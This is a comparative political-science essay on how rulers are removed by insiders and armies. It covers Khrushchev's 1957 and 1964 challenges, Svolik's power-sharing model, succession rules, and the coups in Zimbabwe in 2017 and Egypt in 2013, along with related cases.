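Brezhnev helped save Khrushchev in 1957, but by 1964 he was helping to lead the plot against him. This time the plotters spent months recruiting regional party officials, who held many of the Central Committee's seats. Khrushchev had given these officials a reason to listen by requiring regular turnover in party bodies. The plotters also won over Vladimir Semichastny, the new head of the KGB, and eventually the defence minister.

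Khrushchev had some warning. A former bodyguard of one of the plotters told Khrushchev's son about the conspiracy. Khrushchev asked Mikoyan to look into it but still left for a holiday on the Black Sea. Dissent's *Khrushchev in Retirement* describes him there as energetic and busy receiving foreign visitors. On 12 October, the day the Soviet Union launched three cosmonauts into orbit, his colleagues called him back to Moscow.

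By the time Khrushchev arrived, the KGB had replaced the guards at his Moscow home and Central Committee members were gathering in the capital. The Presidium attacked him for two days, and only Mikoyan argued for letting him keep one of his posts. He agreed to resign on 14 October, and the Central Committee approved his resignation the same day. The official complaints against him were mainly domestic. The Wilson Center's *Stenographic Protocol of the II Plenary Session of the Central Committee* (1964) records Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, reading them to his own Central Committee. One was that Khrushchev had favoured his family by sending his son-in-law abroad on state business.

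The 1964 plot should have been harder to keep secret than the 1957 one because more people knew about it, but the agency most likely to uncover it had joined it. In 1957 Khrushchev's allies could still reach Zhukov by telephone and fly in supporters. In 1964 the plotters controlled Khrushchev's guards and had already won over the Central Committee members he might have called on.

Khrushchev's absence from Moscow also helped the plotters. In the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev and Khrushchev* (1991), the Soviet specialist Arnold Horelick pointed out that a leader on holiday has less opportunity to organize resistance. Horelick was commenting on the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, who was also on holiday. That coup collapsed within days, so isolating a leader is not enough if other people can organize resistance without him.

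Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, disputes that Khrushchev's policies had made his fall inevitable, pointing to countermeasures he could have taken and to the plotters' own belief that they were running a serious risk. The comparison with 1957 supports this argument, since Khrushchev survived then with even less preparation. But the KGB, the Central Committee and Khrushchev's closest allies had all changed sides by 1964, so two cases cannot show which change mattered most.

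### Why study a vote as if it were a coup?

Powell and Thyne count only illegal attempts, so a vote under party rules falls outside their definition of a coup. Deutscher (1965), a historian of the Soviet Union, called the 1964 removal a palace revolt combined with "a quasi-democratic vote at the Central Committee". In 1957 it was unclear which side was breaking the rules.

Such cases are still useful for understanding palace coups. In both, the people voting knew that armed force might enforce the result, and like military plotters, they had to learn who would join them before the ruler found out. Participants in a failed palace coup rarely explain themselves on the record, but the Central Committee's stenographers took down eight days of argument. Lists of coups may also omit some of the best-prepared removals, because a ruler who sees that he has no support may resign before anyone breaks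 the law.

### Svolik's model of power-sharing

Khrushchev's colleagues had done well under his leadership, so it is not obvious why they would risk everything to end it. The political scientist Milan Svolik offers an explanation in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. A dictator and his allies divide power, but they have no independent court to enforce the division. The dictator can use his position to enlarge his share, for example by putting a friend in charge of the police. He has reason to do this in small steps that his allies may not notice. Each step makes the next one safer, because it weakens the people who could stop him.

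A ruler's allies can deter him from breaking their bargain only by credibly threatening to remove him, but they cannot see everything he does. Bulganin once complained to Serov that the KGB sent its reports only to Khrushchev, and Serov replied that this was the approved procedure. Bulganin could have seen this as routine paperwork or as a takeover of the security police. If allies wait for proof, the ruler may become too strong to remove, but if they act on every suspicion, they will sometimes attack a ruler who has kept the bargain.

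In a simplified example with invented numbers, another year in office is worth 100 to a ruler, or 120 if he also takes some of his allies' power, and losing office is worth nothing. His allies receive an alarming report 80 percent of the time if he takes the power, and 20 percent of the time, because of false rumours, if he does not. They respond to a share *q* of alarming reports with a coup, which has a 50 percent chance of success.

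An honest ruler then has a 0.2 × *q* × 0.5 = 0.1*q* chance of falling, and a grasping one has a 0.8 × *q* × 0.5 = 0.4*q* chance. Honesty pays if

100 × (1 − 0.1*q*) ≥ 120 × (1 − 0.4*q*),

which requires *q* to be at least 20/38, or about 53 percent. The allies have to act on just over half of all alarming reports. Even if this keeps the ruler honest, false rumours will lead to a needless coup attempt in about 10.5 percent of years (0.2 × 0.53). And if he does take the power, his allies will fail to respond about 58 percent of the time, either because they hear nothing or because they let the report pass.

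Suppose that earlier gains have made the ruler stronger, so that a coup has only a 20 percent chance of success. The same calculation then requires *q* to be at least 1.3, which is impossible, so even allies who responded to every report could not deter him. Svolik calls such a regime an established dictatorship, as opposed to a contested one, where the allies can still credibly threaten the ruler. An established dictator resembles the personalist rulers discussed earlier. The model also implies that a ruler's risk of removal changes with time in office.

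The model fits the 1957 conflict well, because Khrushchev's colleagues were reacting to his growing share of power, but it fits the outcome less well. In the model, the ruler's allies are a single group whose strength determines whether he falls. In 1957, most of Khrushchev's closest colleagues turned against him, but he found a different group to overrule them.

### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik identifies 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of removal was clear. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

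The figure of about two thirds is therefore right, but it is a share of unconstitutional removals. It leaves out dictators who died naturally in office or left through a lawful process, including a vote by a ruling body, so it would seem to exclude Khrushchev. It also gives extra weight to countries like Bolivia, where many rulers held power only briefly. The data show where the threat to a dictator usually comes from, but not how likely a given dictator is to lose power.

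### Councils and parties

If poor information causes needless coups, regular meetings should prevent some of them. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that parties, legislatures and ruling councils make authoritarian power-sharing more stable. Allies who meet the ruler regularly can ask what he is doing and compare what they know.

In the example, suppose a council raises the chance of detecting a real power grab to 95 percent and cuts false alarms to 5 percent. If a coup still has a 50 percent chance of success, the allies need to act on about 37 percent of alarming reports. An honest ruler would then face a needless coup attempt in roughly 2 percent of years, down from 10.5 percent.

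Having a party does not guarantee this. Boix and Svolik report that between 80 and 90 percent of dictatorships had one from 1950 to 1990, and coups were common in those decades. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that real power-sharing needs both a division of the spoils and a way to enforce the deal. A party whose leaders owe their positions entirely to the ruler cannot enforce it.

Autocracies with elected legislatures have had fewer coups, which is consistent with the theory. But rulers who feel secure may be more willing to tolerate a legislature, which would produce the same pattern. In the Soviet Union, the men who removed Khrushchev decided that no one should again be both first secretary and premier. Brezhnev became first secretary and held the post until his death 18 years later. That is what the theory predicts, but his colleagues may also have left him alone because he threatened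 their jobs less than Khrushchev had.

### Purges as cause and effect

A ruler who dismisses allies he distrusts removes people who could organize a coup, but he also gives those who remain a reason to strike first. The link between purges and coup attempts in the extreme bounds analysis was nearly as strong when Gassebner and colleagues compared each country only with itself, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain it. One more purge in a year was associated with a 0.43 percentage point rise in the monthly probability of an attempt, which more than doubles the base rate.

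Reverse causation might explain the link between purges and coup attempts. After June 1957, Khrushchev expelled the leading plotters from the Central Committee, and in October he dismissed Zhukov, whose support had just saved him. The analysis would count purges like these as predictors of a coup attempt that came earlier in the same year. *The Morning After* (Bokobza et al., 2022) finds that autocrats purge more ministers after failed coups, especially those in senior or strategic posts.

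In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017), Jun Koga Sudduth argues that dictators purge rivals who are temporarily too weak to retaliate, such as soon after a successful coup. Zhukov's dismissal fits this argument, since Khrushchev had already defeated the rivals who might have allied with him.

Purges after failed coups make purging look more dangerous than it is, while purges in safe periods make it look less dangerous. The positive link in the extreme bounds analysis therefore does not show whether a purge would raise or lower a particular ruler's risk. Khrushchev purged his strongest rivals but replaced them with people who later ousted him.

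### When colleagues can remove a ruler

The ruler's colleagues must have power that he has not given them or cannot quickly take back. They must also expect him to take more of it if they do nothing, because otherwise they have little reason to risk what they already have.

Colleagues who want to remove a ruler must learn each other's intentions without alerting him. A council that meets regularly makes this easier, but the most dangerous stage is recruiting people outside it, especially if the security police still report to the ruler.

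If a larger body can overrule the ruler's colleagues, they also need to win its support before they act or prevent the ruler from appealing to it. The people who control armed force, transport and communications must at least stay neutral until that body has decided.

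## Zimbabwe 2017: long tenure and an unsettled succession

Robert Mugabe was 93 in November 2017 and had governed Zimbabwe since independence in 1980. He could not have lasted much longer even without a coup, and the generals who overthrew him were fighting mainly over who would succeed him. Khrushchev, by contrast, was healthy, and his colleagues removed him because they feared what he would do next.

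### From a dismissal to a resignation

Two factions of the ruling party, ZANU-PF, competed over who would succeed the president. One backed Emmerson Mnangagwa, a vice-president since December 2014. He had the support of General Constantino Chiwenga, the commander of the armed forces, and of many veterans of the 1970s war against white rule. The other faction, known as G40, consisted mostly of politicians who had not fought in that war, and it included the president's wife, Grace.

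Tendi's *The Motivations and Dynamics of Zimbabwe's 2017 Military Coup* reconstructs the coup from interviews with officers, officials and the two civilians who mediated. On 4 November, party supporters booed Grace Mugabe at a rally. The president blamed Mnangagwa and dismissed him on 6 November. Chiwenga was in China, so the acting commander, Philip Sibanda, had two soldiers help Mnangagwa leave through Mozambique. When Chiwenga flew home days later, police tried to arrest him at the airport and soldiers stopped them.

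The generals asked Mugabe to skip his regular press briefing on the morning of Monday 13 November and meet them instead, but he refused. That afternoon Chiwenga told reporters that the purge of war veterans from the party must stop and that the military "will not hesitate to step in". At a private meeting the same day, he asked the commanders of the main army and air force units to support a temporary takeover, and they agreed.

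On the night of 14 November, a few hundred soldiers confined Mugabe to his house, occupied the state broadcaster, seized a police armoury and began disarming intelligence officers. The commander of the Presidential Guard had sided with Chiwenga, so nobody defended the president. War veterans organized a huge march in support of the army on 18 November. ZANU-PF removed Mugabe as its leader the next day, and he resigned on 21 November while parliament was impeaching him. Mnangagwa became president and made Chiwenga a vice-president.

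### Why the generals did not wait

Many accounts treat Mnangagwa's dismissal as the trigger for the coup. Beardsworth, Cheeseman and Tinhu (2019), in *Zimbabwe*, describe the operation as a bid to transfer power to him. Tendi argues that the trigger was Mugabe's refusal to meet the generals on 13 November, because it left them no option but force. But much of the evidence for this comes from participants in the coup, who have an interest in saying they tried to talk first. The army had also helped Mnangagwa escape and resisted the police before then. The dismissal probably began the confrontation, and the refusal ended the last chance of a settlement.

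The generals had good reason to think they would lose their positions if they waited. Mugabe had said in July that he intended to retire the military leadership. Some officers expected the police to arrest them for corruption in diamond mining and in a state farming programme, and one told Tendi that they kept rifles in the boots of their cars. In the earlier formula, these threats lowered *S*, the value of the status quo. The chance of success, *p*, would also fall once the president replaced the generals, because they could no longer give orders to troops.

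Chiwenga had a personal stake as well. In 2014, a senior officer told Tendi that Chiwenga planned to become Mnangagwa's vice-president and then succeed him. Mnangagwa's dismissal therefore also damaged the prospects of people who hoped to succeed him.

It is less certain whom Mugabe wanted instead. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, writes that Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa to make his own wife successor. According to Nehanda Radio, Mugabe said in July 2018 that he had chosen the politician Sydney Sekeramayi, though by then he had an obvious reason to play down his wife's role. Either choice would have excluded Mnangagwa from the succession.

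### Keeping a constitutional appearance

Early on 15 November, Major General Sibusiso Moyo went on television to say that this was "not a military takeover of government". He referred to Mugabe by all his titles, said that he was safe, and claimed that the army was pursuing only "criminals around him". Africa Is Country's *Who benefits from the military coup in Zimbabwe?* (2017) points out that such assurances usually mean that the ruler is under arrest, and calls this kind of operation a "guardian coup". On 17 November the generals let Mugabe preside over a university graduation. They left the party and parliament to formally remove him.

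The military had a practical reason for this performance, because the African Union can suspend or sanction a country after an unconstitutional change of government, and southern Africa's regional organization also tends to oppose coups. Neither organization punished Zimbabwe. Yet only the president can constitutionally deploy the armed forces, and Mugabe had not authorized the operation. Soldiers also killed at least one intelligence officer. Mugabe's resignation was lawful in form, but the way the military obtained it fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup.

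### How risk changes over a ruler's time in office

Rulers usually face the most danger when they are new, because they have not yet put loyal people in key posts or found out who opposes them. Svolik's model implies that the danger falls if a ruler gains power faster than his allies can respond.

How a ruler took office also helps predict how they will leave it. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that 158 of the 308 leaders (51 percent) who came to power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also left irregularly, compared with 213 of the 1,472 (14 percent) who took office by regular means. Part of this gap probably arises because the second group includes elected leaders in stable democracies. *The rise predicts the fall* (2018) covers only non-democratic leaders and finds that those who demonstrate strength in taking power are substantially less likely to be ousted than those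 who arrive through normal succession or a reshuffle within the elite.

These differences make it hard to tell whether time in office itself protects a ruler. Rulers who last may have been safer from the start, as may countries that go a long time without a coup. If half of all rulers faced a 20 percent risk of a coup every year and half faced 2 percent (invented numbers), the average risk among those still in office would fall from 11 percent in the first year to 4 percent after ten years, although no ruler had become any safer. In real data, the risk could fall because rulers consolidate power, because weak rulers are removed early, or both.

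The same problem could hide a rise in risk late in a ruler's life, because those who reach old age in office are mostly the strong ones. There is good reason to expect such a rise, since allies stay loyal partly for future rewards, which a dying ruler can't promise. These allies may prefer to replace him while they can still control the outcome. In September 2015, Mugabe read parliament a speech he had given a month earlier and did not notice. His press secretary later told Tendi that each day without a decision reduced Mugabe's chances of managing the succession.

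The statistical evidence on age is limited. Sharman trained a random forest on autocracies in 103 countries between 1961 and 2006 and found that the leader's age was among the most useful of 23 variables for predicting successful coups. This result does not show whether risk rises or falls with age. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) found that each additional year of age at accession was associated with a roughly 2 percent higher risk that a European monarch would lose the throne. They compared monarchs at the same point in their reigns, so those who started older were also older when compared. The association was not significant under a narrower definition of deposition.

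A ruler's death is also less dangerous for his regime than his allies might fear. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) describes a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 percent of cases. But these rulers' allies had let them stay in office until they died, so the figure may be a poor guide to regimes that were already fighting over the succession. Individual ministers and generals can also lose everything even if the regime survives.

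### The dilemma of naming an heir

A ruler can reassure his allies by naming a successor, since they then know whom to support when he dies. But an heir gains followers and resources from his position and may not want to wait, a danger that the political scientist John Herz called the crown-prince problem in 1952. If the ruler names nobody, he avoids creating this rival but leaves his allies to prepare for a struggle over the succession, and some may decide to strike first.

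The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, largely solves the dilemma because everyone knows who the heir is and he is usually young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

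| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Only kings who were already secure may have been able to impose primogeniture, so Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself, using the 12 states that changed their succession rule. After controlling for factors including parliaments, religion and foreign threats, they found that a monarch's risk of deposition at any given time was 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. Where brothers inherited, the risk was about 2.6 times as high as under election. An heir close to the monarch's own age therefore seems to have been more dangerous than having no heir.

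This evidence is strong for a historical question, but it may overstate the effect. A state could still have adopted primogeniture when its king was unusually strong. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law only if it produced at least one orderly succession and the new monarch survived his first year. That rule excludes laws that failed on their first use, and most of the changes were towards primogeniture.

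### Succession rules in modern dictatorships

*Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, an early version of a paper by Anne Meng, examined successions in dictatorships worldwide from 1946 to 2015. It found that hereditary successions were very rare and that having a ruling party was not a strong predictor of a peaceful succession. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) argues that constitutional rules work better because they reduce the threat of a coup against the ruler and give the successor enough authority to take over peacefully.

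Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, also find that succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts. They argue that some ambitious insiders have more to gain by waiting than by plotting, which makes them harder for plotters to recruit. Meng adds that a designated successor makes a coup harder, because plotters must defeat the successor as well as the ruler.

Sharman objects that these studies may have cause and effect reversed. If only secure rulers name an heir, regimes with heirs will have fewer coups even if the heirs do nothing to prevent them. Sharman estimated each country's yearly coup risk and found that when it was ten percentage points higher than usual, the country was about four to five percentage points less likely to have a vice-president. This is a large difference, since only 20 percent of country-years had one. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015) studied 169 long-serving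 dictators and argue, consistent with Sharman's objection, that rulers appoint successors only when they can remove them.

Sharman's example suggests another explanation for part of this result. In El Salvador, estimated coup risk more than doubled in the year after the October 1979 coup, and the vice-presidency was vacant for most of that year because the new junta had suspended it. A recent coup can therefore both raise the risk of another and leave the vice-presidency vacant, without any ruler having judged an heir too dangerous.

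Zimbabwe shows why having a vice-president may not be enough to settle the succession. Mugabe introduced a vice-president in 1987, at the height of his power, and a second one in 1990. Sharman describes how he later played potential successors against each other so that none could challenge him. This worked for years, but it also meant that no heir's position was secure. Mugabe could dismiss a vice-president more easily than a European king could dismiss his eldest son, and he dismissed Mnangagwa after less than three years in the post.

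A formal model in *Last step to the throne* predicts that conflict between a ruler and a successor is most likely in the middle of their relationship, because a ruler near death has less reason to replace an heir. Mugabe, however, removed his vice-president at 93. The model includes only the ruler and the successor, whereas in Zimbabwe the rival faction also stood to gain from the vice-president's removal.

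### Mexico: a fixed end to every presidency

Between 1934 and 2000, Mexico's ruling party, later called the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), transferred power peacefully 11 times, once every six years. Powell and Thyne list no coup attempts there. Each president served a single term and chose his successor from the cabinet, a practice called the *dedazo*, or "pointing of the finger".

Sharman emphasizes the timing of this choice. The president kept three or four ministers apparently in contention for as long as possible, then told the party his choice. The party united behind the winner before the losers could organize. The heir had only months to wait, so he had little reason to seize power early. The losers knew that the new president would also leave after six years. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, nobody knew when Mugabe would go, and whoever replaced him might rule for decades.

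The single-term rule does not fully explain Mexico's orderly successions. Lehoucq found that Mexico's rulers had also purged their rivals from the security forces. A president with a hostile army might not have been able to hand over power on schedule. But the rule did limit how much anyone could lose in any one succession.

### Elections as moments of risk

Elections in dictatorships can also help rulers stay in power. Rød (2012) argues in *Institutions Under Authoritarianism and Coup Attempts* that autocrats use elections, parties and legislatures to share the spoils with potential rivals and to learn about the opposition. In *Cues to Coup Plotters*, Tore Wig and Rød argue that an election can have the opposite effect if a poor result or protests afterwards reveal that the ruler is weak. Insiders may then remove him to prevent a revolution in which they would lose their own positions. Gabon's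 guard staged its coup just after a disputed election result, although its officers may have planned it beforehand.

An army may still support a ruler after a bad election result. When Mugabe lost the first round of the 2008 presidential election, senior officers organized violence against opposition voters to help him win the second. If he had lost, an opposition government with no ties to the liberation war would probably have taken power. In 2017, senior officers could replace him with an ally.

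An approaching election can also force a decision on the succession. Zimbabwe was due to vote in 2018, and in September 2017 Mugabe named five people to run his party's campaign, only one of whom belonged to Mnangagwa's faction. The war veterans saw this as further evidence that Mugabe meant to hand the party to G40.

### When an unsettled succession can lead to a coup

Insiders must expect the ruler to leave soon but not know exactly when, and the choice of successor must matter greatly to them. The choice matters most when the next ruler could dismiss or prosecute them and might stay in power for decades.

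They must also doubt that any rule will bind the ruler's choice of heir. If he can change the heir at will, each faction has to keep fighting for his favour, and the losing side has little reason to trust a promise about its future.

The losing side must control armed force and have only a limited time to use it. It also needs a successor whom other insiders will accept, because otherwise removing the ruler would only start the struggle they wanted to avoid.

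## Egypt 2013: mass protest, polarization and civilians who call in the army

Egypt's mass protests came before the army acted, unlike those in Zimbabwe, where crowds marched in support of the army after it had confined the president. On 30 June 2013, at least a million people demanded that President Mohamed Morsi leave office. Some of their leaders asked the army to take their side, and three days later it removed him.

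### From a petition to a coup

Two years earlier, in February 2011, Egypt's generals had forced the dictator Hosni Mubarak from the presidency after 18 days of protest. A military council then governed until Morsi won the country's first free presidential election in June 2012. Morsi belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that Mubarak had repressed. In November 2012 he tried to give himself near-absolute power by decree, and his allies then pushed through a new constitution. More than two thirds of the electorate did not vote in the referendum on it, according to MERIP's *Rays of Hope in Egypt* (2013).

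In April 2013 activists founded Tamarod ("rebellion") and began a petition for early presidential elections. Carnegie Endowment's *Tamarod* (2013) reports that the group claimed 2 million signatures within ten days and 22 million by the end of June, a figure nobody can verify. Days before the protests, Tamarod called on the presidential guards to arrest Morsi (Daily News Egypt's *In Pictures* (2013)).

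The Wilson Center's *How Egypt Unraveled* describes what followed. On 24 June General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the defence minister and army chief, warned that the army had to keep Egypt out of "a dark tunnel of conflict". On 30 June Morsi's opponents and supporters held rival demonstrations across the country. The next day Tamarod gave Morsi until 5 p.m. on 2 July to resign and urged the army, police and judiciary to side with the crowds. Sisi gave the government 48 hours to meet the people's demands, and the army denied in a second statement that this meant a coup. Morsi refused to resign. On 3 July Sisi announced Morsi's removal, suspended the constitution and named the chief justice, Adly Mansour, interim president.

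Morsi's supporters protested for months, and by October security forces had killed at least a thousand of them. Sisi became president in 2014.

### How spontaneous were the protests?

People close to the military said that between 14 and 33 million Egyptians protested on 30 June. Ketchley, in *How Egypt's generals used street protests to stage a coup*, added up the crowd sizes that Egyptian media reported for more than 140 protests and got a total of just over 1 million. That is still an enormous protest, but far fewer people than voted for Morsi.

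The security services also helped to organize the protests. Reuters interviewed dozens of officials for *The real force behind Egypt's 'revolution of the state'*, an investigation republished by Egypt Independent. Its sources in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police, said that intelligence officers had urged discontented young activists to take to the streets about six weeks before Tamarod began. Police officers later signed Tamarod's petition and helped to collect signatures. These sources spoke anonymously in 2013, when many Egyptians were praising the police for their part in Morsi's fall, so they may have exaggerated the security services' role.

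Foreign money may also have supported the protests. Recordings leaked in 2015 suggest that the United Arab Emirates paid Egypt's Defence Ministry for a protest campaign, according to The New York Times' *Recordings Suggest Emirates and Egyptian Military Pushed Ousting of Morsi* (2015). No one could authenticate the recordings, and Egyptian officials called them fabricated, according to The Daily Beast's *Recordings Show UAE Backed Morsi Ousting*. However, an article archived by News Sniffer reports that American officials concluded that the Emirates had covertly funded protests against Morsi.

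Ketchley still accepts that Morsi faced significant popular opposition, and found that protests were larger in the provinces where his opponents had done well in 2012. *The Popular Roots of Egypt's Counterrevolution* argues that the military's strength and ambition did not make the outcome inevitable. The security services probably helped real opponents to organize, and made protest safer by showing that the police would not defend the Brotherhood. Attackers hit Brotherhood offices more than 40 times in the two weeks before the coup, while police officers publicly said they would not protect the buildings.

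This complicates the use of protest as a predictor. If officers who already want a coup encourage people to protest, protests will precede coups they did not cause. Gerling's rainfall study largely avoids this problem and still linked protest to more coup attempts.

### Coup or revolution?

Many of Morsi's opponents refused to call his removal a coup. Mohamed ElBaradei, an opposition leader who became Mansour's vice-president, told CNN that it was a "recall" (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). According to *Revolutions and the Military* (Koehler and Albrecht, 2019), people who call it a revolution point to Morsi's poor record and the size of the protests, while those who call it a coup point to the army's takeover, the repression that followed and Sisi's rise to the presidency.

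Egypt's 2013 takeover was a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition because the defence minister illegally and openly removed the sitting executive, and the definition does not depend on public approval. But some Egyptians believed they were ending an authoritarian government. *Popular Politics in Egypt* (Williamson 2021), a review of research on the period, cites surveys in which more Egyptians considered their country democratic in June 2011, under the generals, than in April 2013, under an elected president.

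### What officers learn from a crowd

Several officers may privately think that a ruler will not last, but none will want to act alone. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) models how protest helps them coordinate. Each citizen knows a little about how the ruler is doing, and the size of a protest reflects their combined knowledge. The protest is also public, so every officer knows that the others have seen it. A secret intelligence report with the same information would help them coordinate less, because its readers could not be sure who else had read it.

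In the model, officers give protest more weight than it deserves as evidence about the ruler, because it also helps them guess what other officers will do. The model predicts that protests will have a stronger effect where the media are free to report them, and Casper and Tyson's data support this. The result favours their explanation over the simpler one that bad government causes both protests and coups, although countries with free media differ from others in many ways.

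In the earlier formula, a protest like this raises *p*, the chance of success. This higher chance may have mattered more to Egypt's generals than any grievance, because the Brotherhood's constitution had preserved the army's secret budget and its businesses. The police had a stronger corporate grievance. Officers told Reuters that the Brotherhood planned to restructure their ministry and might close the police academy, which the Brotherhood denied.

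### When soldiers have to choose a side

Protest can also force the army to take sides. If the police cannot or will not clear the streets, the ruler needs soldiers to do it, and their commanders must either repress the protesters or defect. Egypt's police had already refused Morsi's order to disperse a crowd outside the presidential palace in December 2012. Sisi later justified the coup by saying that the army could not have stopped a civil war once it began (FPRI, *Playing with Fire*, 2014).

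Commanders must also consider whether their troops would obey an order to shoot protesters. In work that Williamson reviews, Ketchley suggests that the generals who abandoned Mubarak in 2011 may have doubted their conscripts' loyalty. If such an order could split the army, commanders may think it safer to remove the ruler.

Koehler and Albrecht studied how often coup attempts occur during mass uprisings in non-democratic regimes, using data from 1945 to 2014. They counted uprisings that had more than 50,000 participants or 3 percent of the population, drew on several social groups, and lasted at least a week unless repression or a resignation ended them sooner. They found 77 uprisings and 22 coup attempts during them, all successful. Senior officers led 18 of the 22, although lower-ranking officers led most attempts in their wider data. The rulers targeted in these 22 coups had been in office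 for about ten years on average, roughly twice as long as the targets of other coups.

Koehler and Albrecht argue that an uprising gives senior officers both an opportunity and a motive for a coup. The officers meet constantly to manage the crisis, so they can sound each other out without arousing suspicion. They also have the most to lose from a revolution, and can remove the ruler to save the system that made them powerful.

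The perfect success rate may reflect commanders' caution more than the power of crowds, since commanders who wait until nearly all their colleagues agree will rarely fail. Most of the uprisings did not lead to a coup, but 22 coups in 77 uprisings is still far above the base rate. The list stretches the term "non-democratic regime" by including Egypt under Morsi, who had won a free election.

### Madagascar: the unit that changed sides twice

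Madagascar's army faced the same choice in 2025. Youth groups calling themselves Gen Z Madagascar began nationwide protests on 25 September, after severe water and power cuts. According to UNDP, President Andry Rajoelina's government imposed curfews the next day, which inflamed the protests. Dissolving the cabinet and attempting dialogue on 8 October did not calm them.

On 11 October part of CAPSAT, an army unit responsible for personnel and technical services, joined the protesters. The unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009. He left the country, the National Assembly began impeachment proceedings, and on 14 October CAPSAT announced it was taking control of the state. Three days later its colonel, Michael Randrianirina, became interim president. The new authorities argue that the impeachment and a ruling by the constitutional court made the transfer lawful. The African Union disagreed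 and suspended Madagascar.

CAPSAT defected sixteen days after the first protest, whereas Egypt's army issued its ultimatum one day after the mass protests. Egypt's generals had been in contact with the protest's organizers beforehand, and activists had briefed Sisi on their plans as early as 25 June, according to an Ahram Online timeline. CAPSAT may have decided to defect only as the government's response failed. It probably helped that its members knew the unit had brought down a president before.

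### Which protests raise the risk

Johnson and Thyne (2018), in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, tested whether the location and methods of protests affect the likelihood of a coup, using data on individual protests and coup attempts between 1951 and 2005. Peace Science Digest's *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups* summarizes their results from 403 coup attempts in 150 countries. Protests near the capital raised the likelihood of a coup by nearly 250 percent, while protests elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protests raised it by nearly 75 percent and violent ones by 13 percent.

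If these increases applied to the base rate of 4 coup attempts per hundred country-years, the rate would be about 14 during protests near the capital, 7 during nonviolent protests and 4.5 during violent ones. The overall risk during nonviolent protest is about one and a half times the risk during violent protest (1.75/1.13). The Digest describes nonviolent protest as six times more effective at bringing about a coup because it compares only the increases (75% and 13%).

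Both mechanisms help explain the results. Commanders stationed in the capital can see a crowd there themselves, and the troops who would have to disperse it are the ones who can reach the palace. Soldiers are also less willing to fire on peaceful protesters. Johnson and Thyne add that foreign governments are less likely to punish officers who act after protests, because the protests make the old government look illegitimate.

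The evidence on location is more convincing than the evidence on violence. In their extreme bounds analysis, Gassebner and colleagues found that riots robustly predicted coups when they compared each country only with itself. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that violent protest barely matters.

### Civilians who start coups and civilians who secure them

The political scientist Salah Ben Hammou distinguishes two ways civilians support coups. Instigation happens beforehand, when civilians try to get soldiers to seize power. They may protest, bribe officers or, as in Iraq in 1963 and Afghanistan in 1978, build secret party cells in the army. Consolidation happens during and after the takeover, when civilians march in support of the soldiers, take up arms with them or accept posts in their government.

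In the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug*, Ben Hammou reports that 189 of 242 successful military coups since 1950 had at least one kind of civilian support. In most of the others, members of a junta removed its leader.

Egypt had both kinds. Tamarod helped instigate the coup, and ElBaradei's appointment helped consolidate it. The main opposition alliance, the National Salvation Front, saluted the police and army after they killed hundreds of people at a Brotherhood protest camp in August. But the instigators did not control the result. Within a week of the coup, Tamarod warned that Mansour's transition plan would create "a new dictatorship".

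Ben Hammou's figure shows that civilian support is normal in successful coups, but it does not show that support causes coups. People often back a coup once it has succeeded, and the figure counts them together with people who called for it in advance. It also leaves out failed coups and appeals that soldiers ignored.

### Brazil: the army did not come

Soldiers ignored such an appeal in Brazil. After Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, his supporters spent weeks calling on the military to stop Lula from taking office. On 8 January 2023, a week after the inauguration, they stormed the National Congress, but the army did not overthrow Lula.

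Powell and Ben Hammou (2023), in *Brazil's 8 January insurrection*, warn against confusing coup advocacy with a coup attempt. The rioters wanted a coup to be carried out by others, who did not try. Court documents also implicated Bolsonaro in a plot that sought to involve top military leaders, so at least some of the pressure on the army came from within the elite.

The first mechanism suggests one reason the riot failed. Everyone already knew that Bolsonaro's supporters rejected the election result, so officers learned little from the riot about Lula's strength. Lula had just won the election, and the riot did not show that any of his voters had abandoned him. The riot was also violent and brief, so commanders never faced weeks of deciding whether to shoot at peaceful crowds.

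### Citizens who want a coup but not military rule

Surveys by Afrobarometer, a research network that polls people across Africa, suggest that many citizens would accept a coup under some conditions. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports that 66 percent of respondents reject military rule, yet 54 percent think the army may legitimately take control when elected leaders abuse their power. Among people aged 18 to 25, 58 percent think so. In the 22 countries with data from a newer question, asked in 2024 and 2025, most people who accepted intervention wanted the army to hand power back to an elected government.

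These answers are consistent if people see the army as a last resort against leaders whom courts and elections can't restrain. But the wording probably raises support for intervention. Respondents had to choose whether the army should never intervene or may do so when leaders "abuse power for their own ends", and the second option assumes that the abuse has happened. In practice, people disagree about whether leaders have abused their power, and soldiers are not neutral judges.

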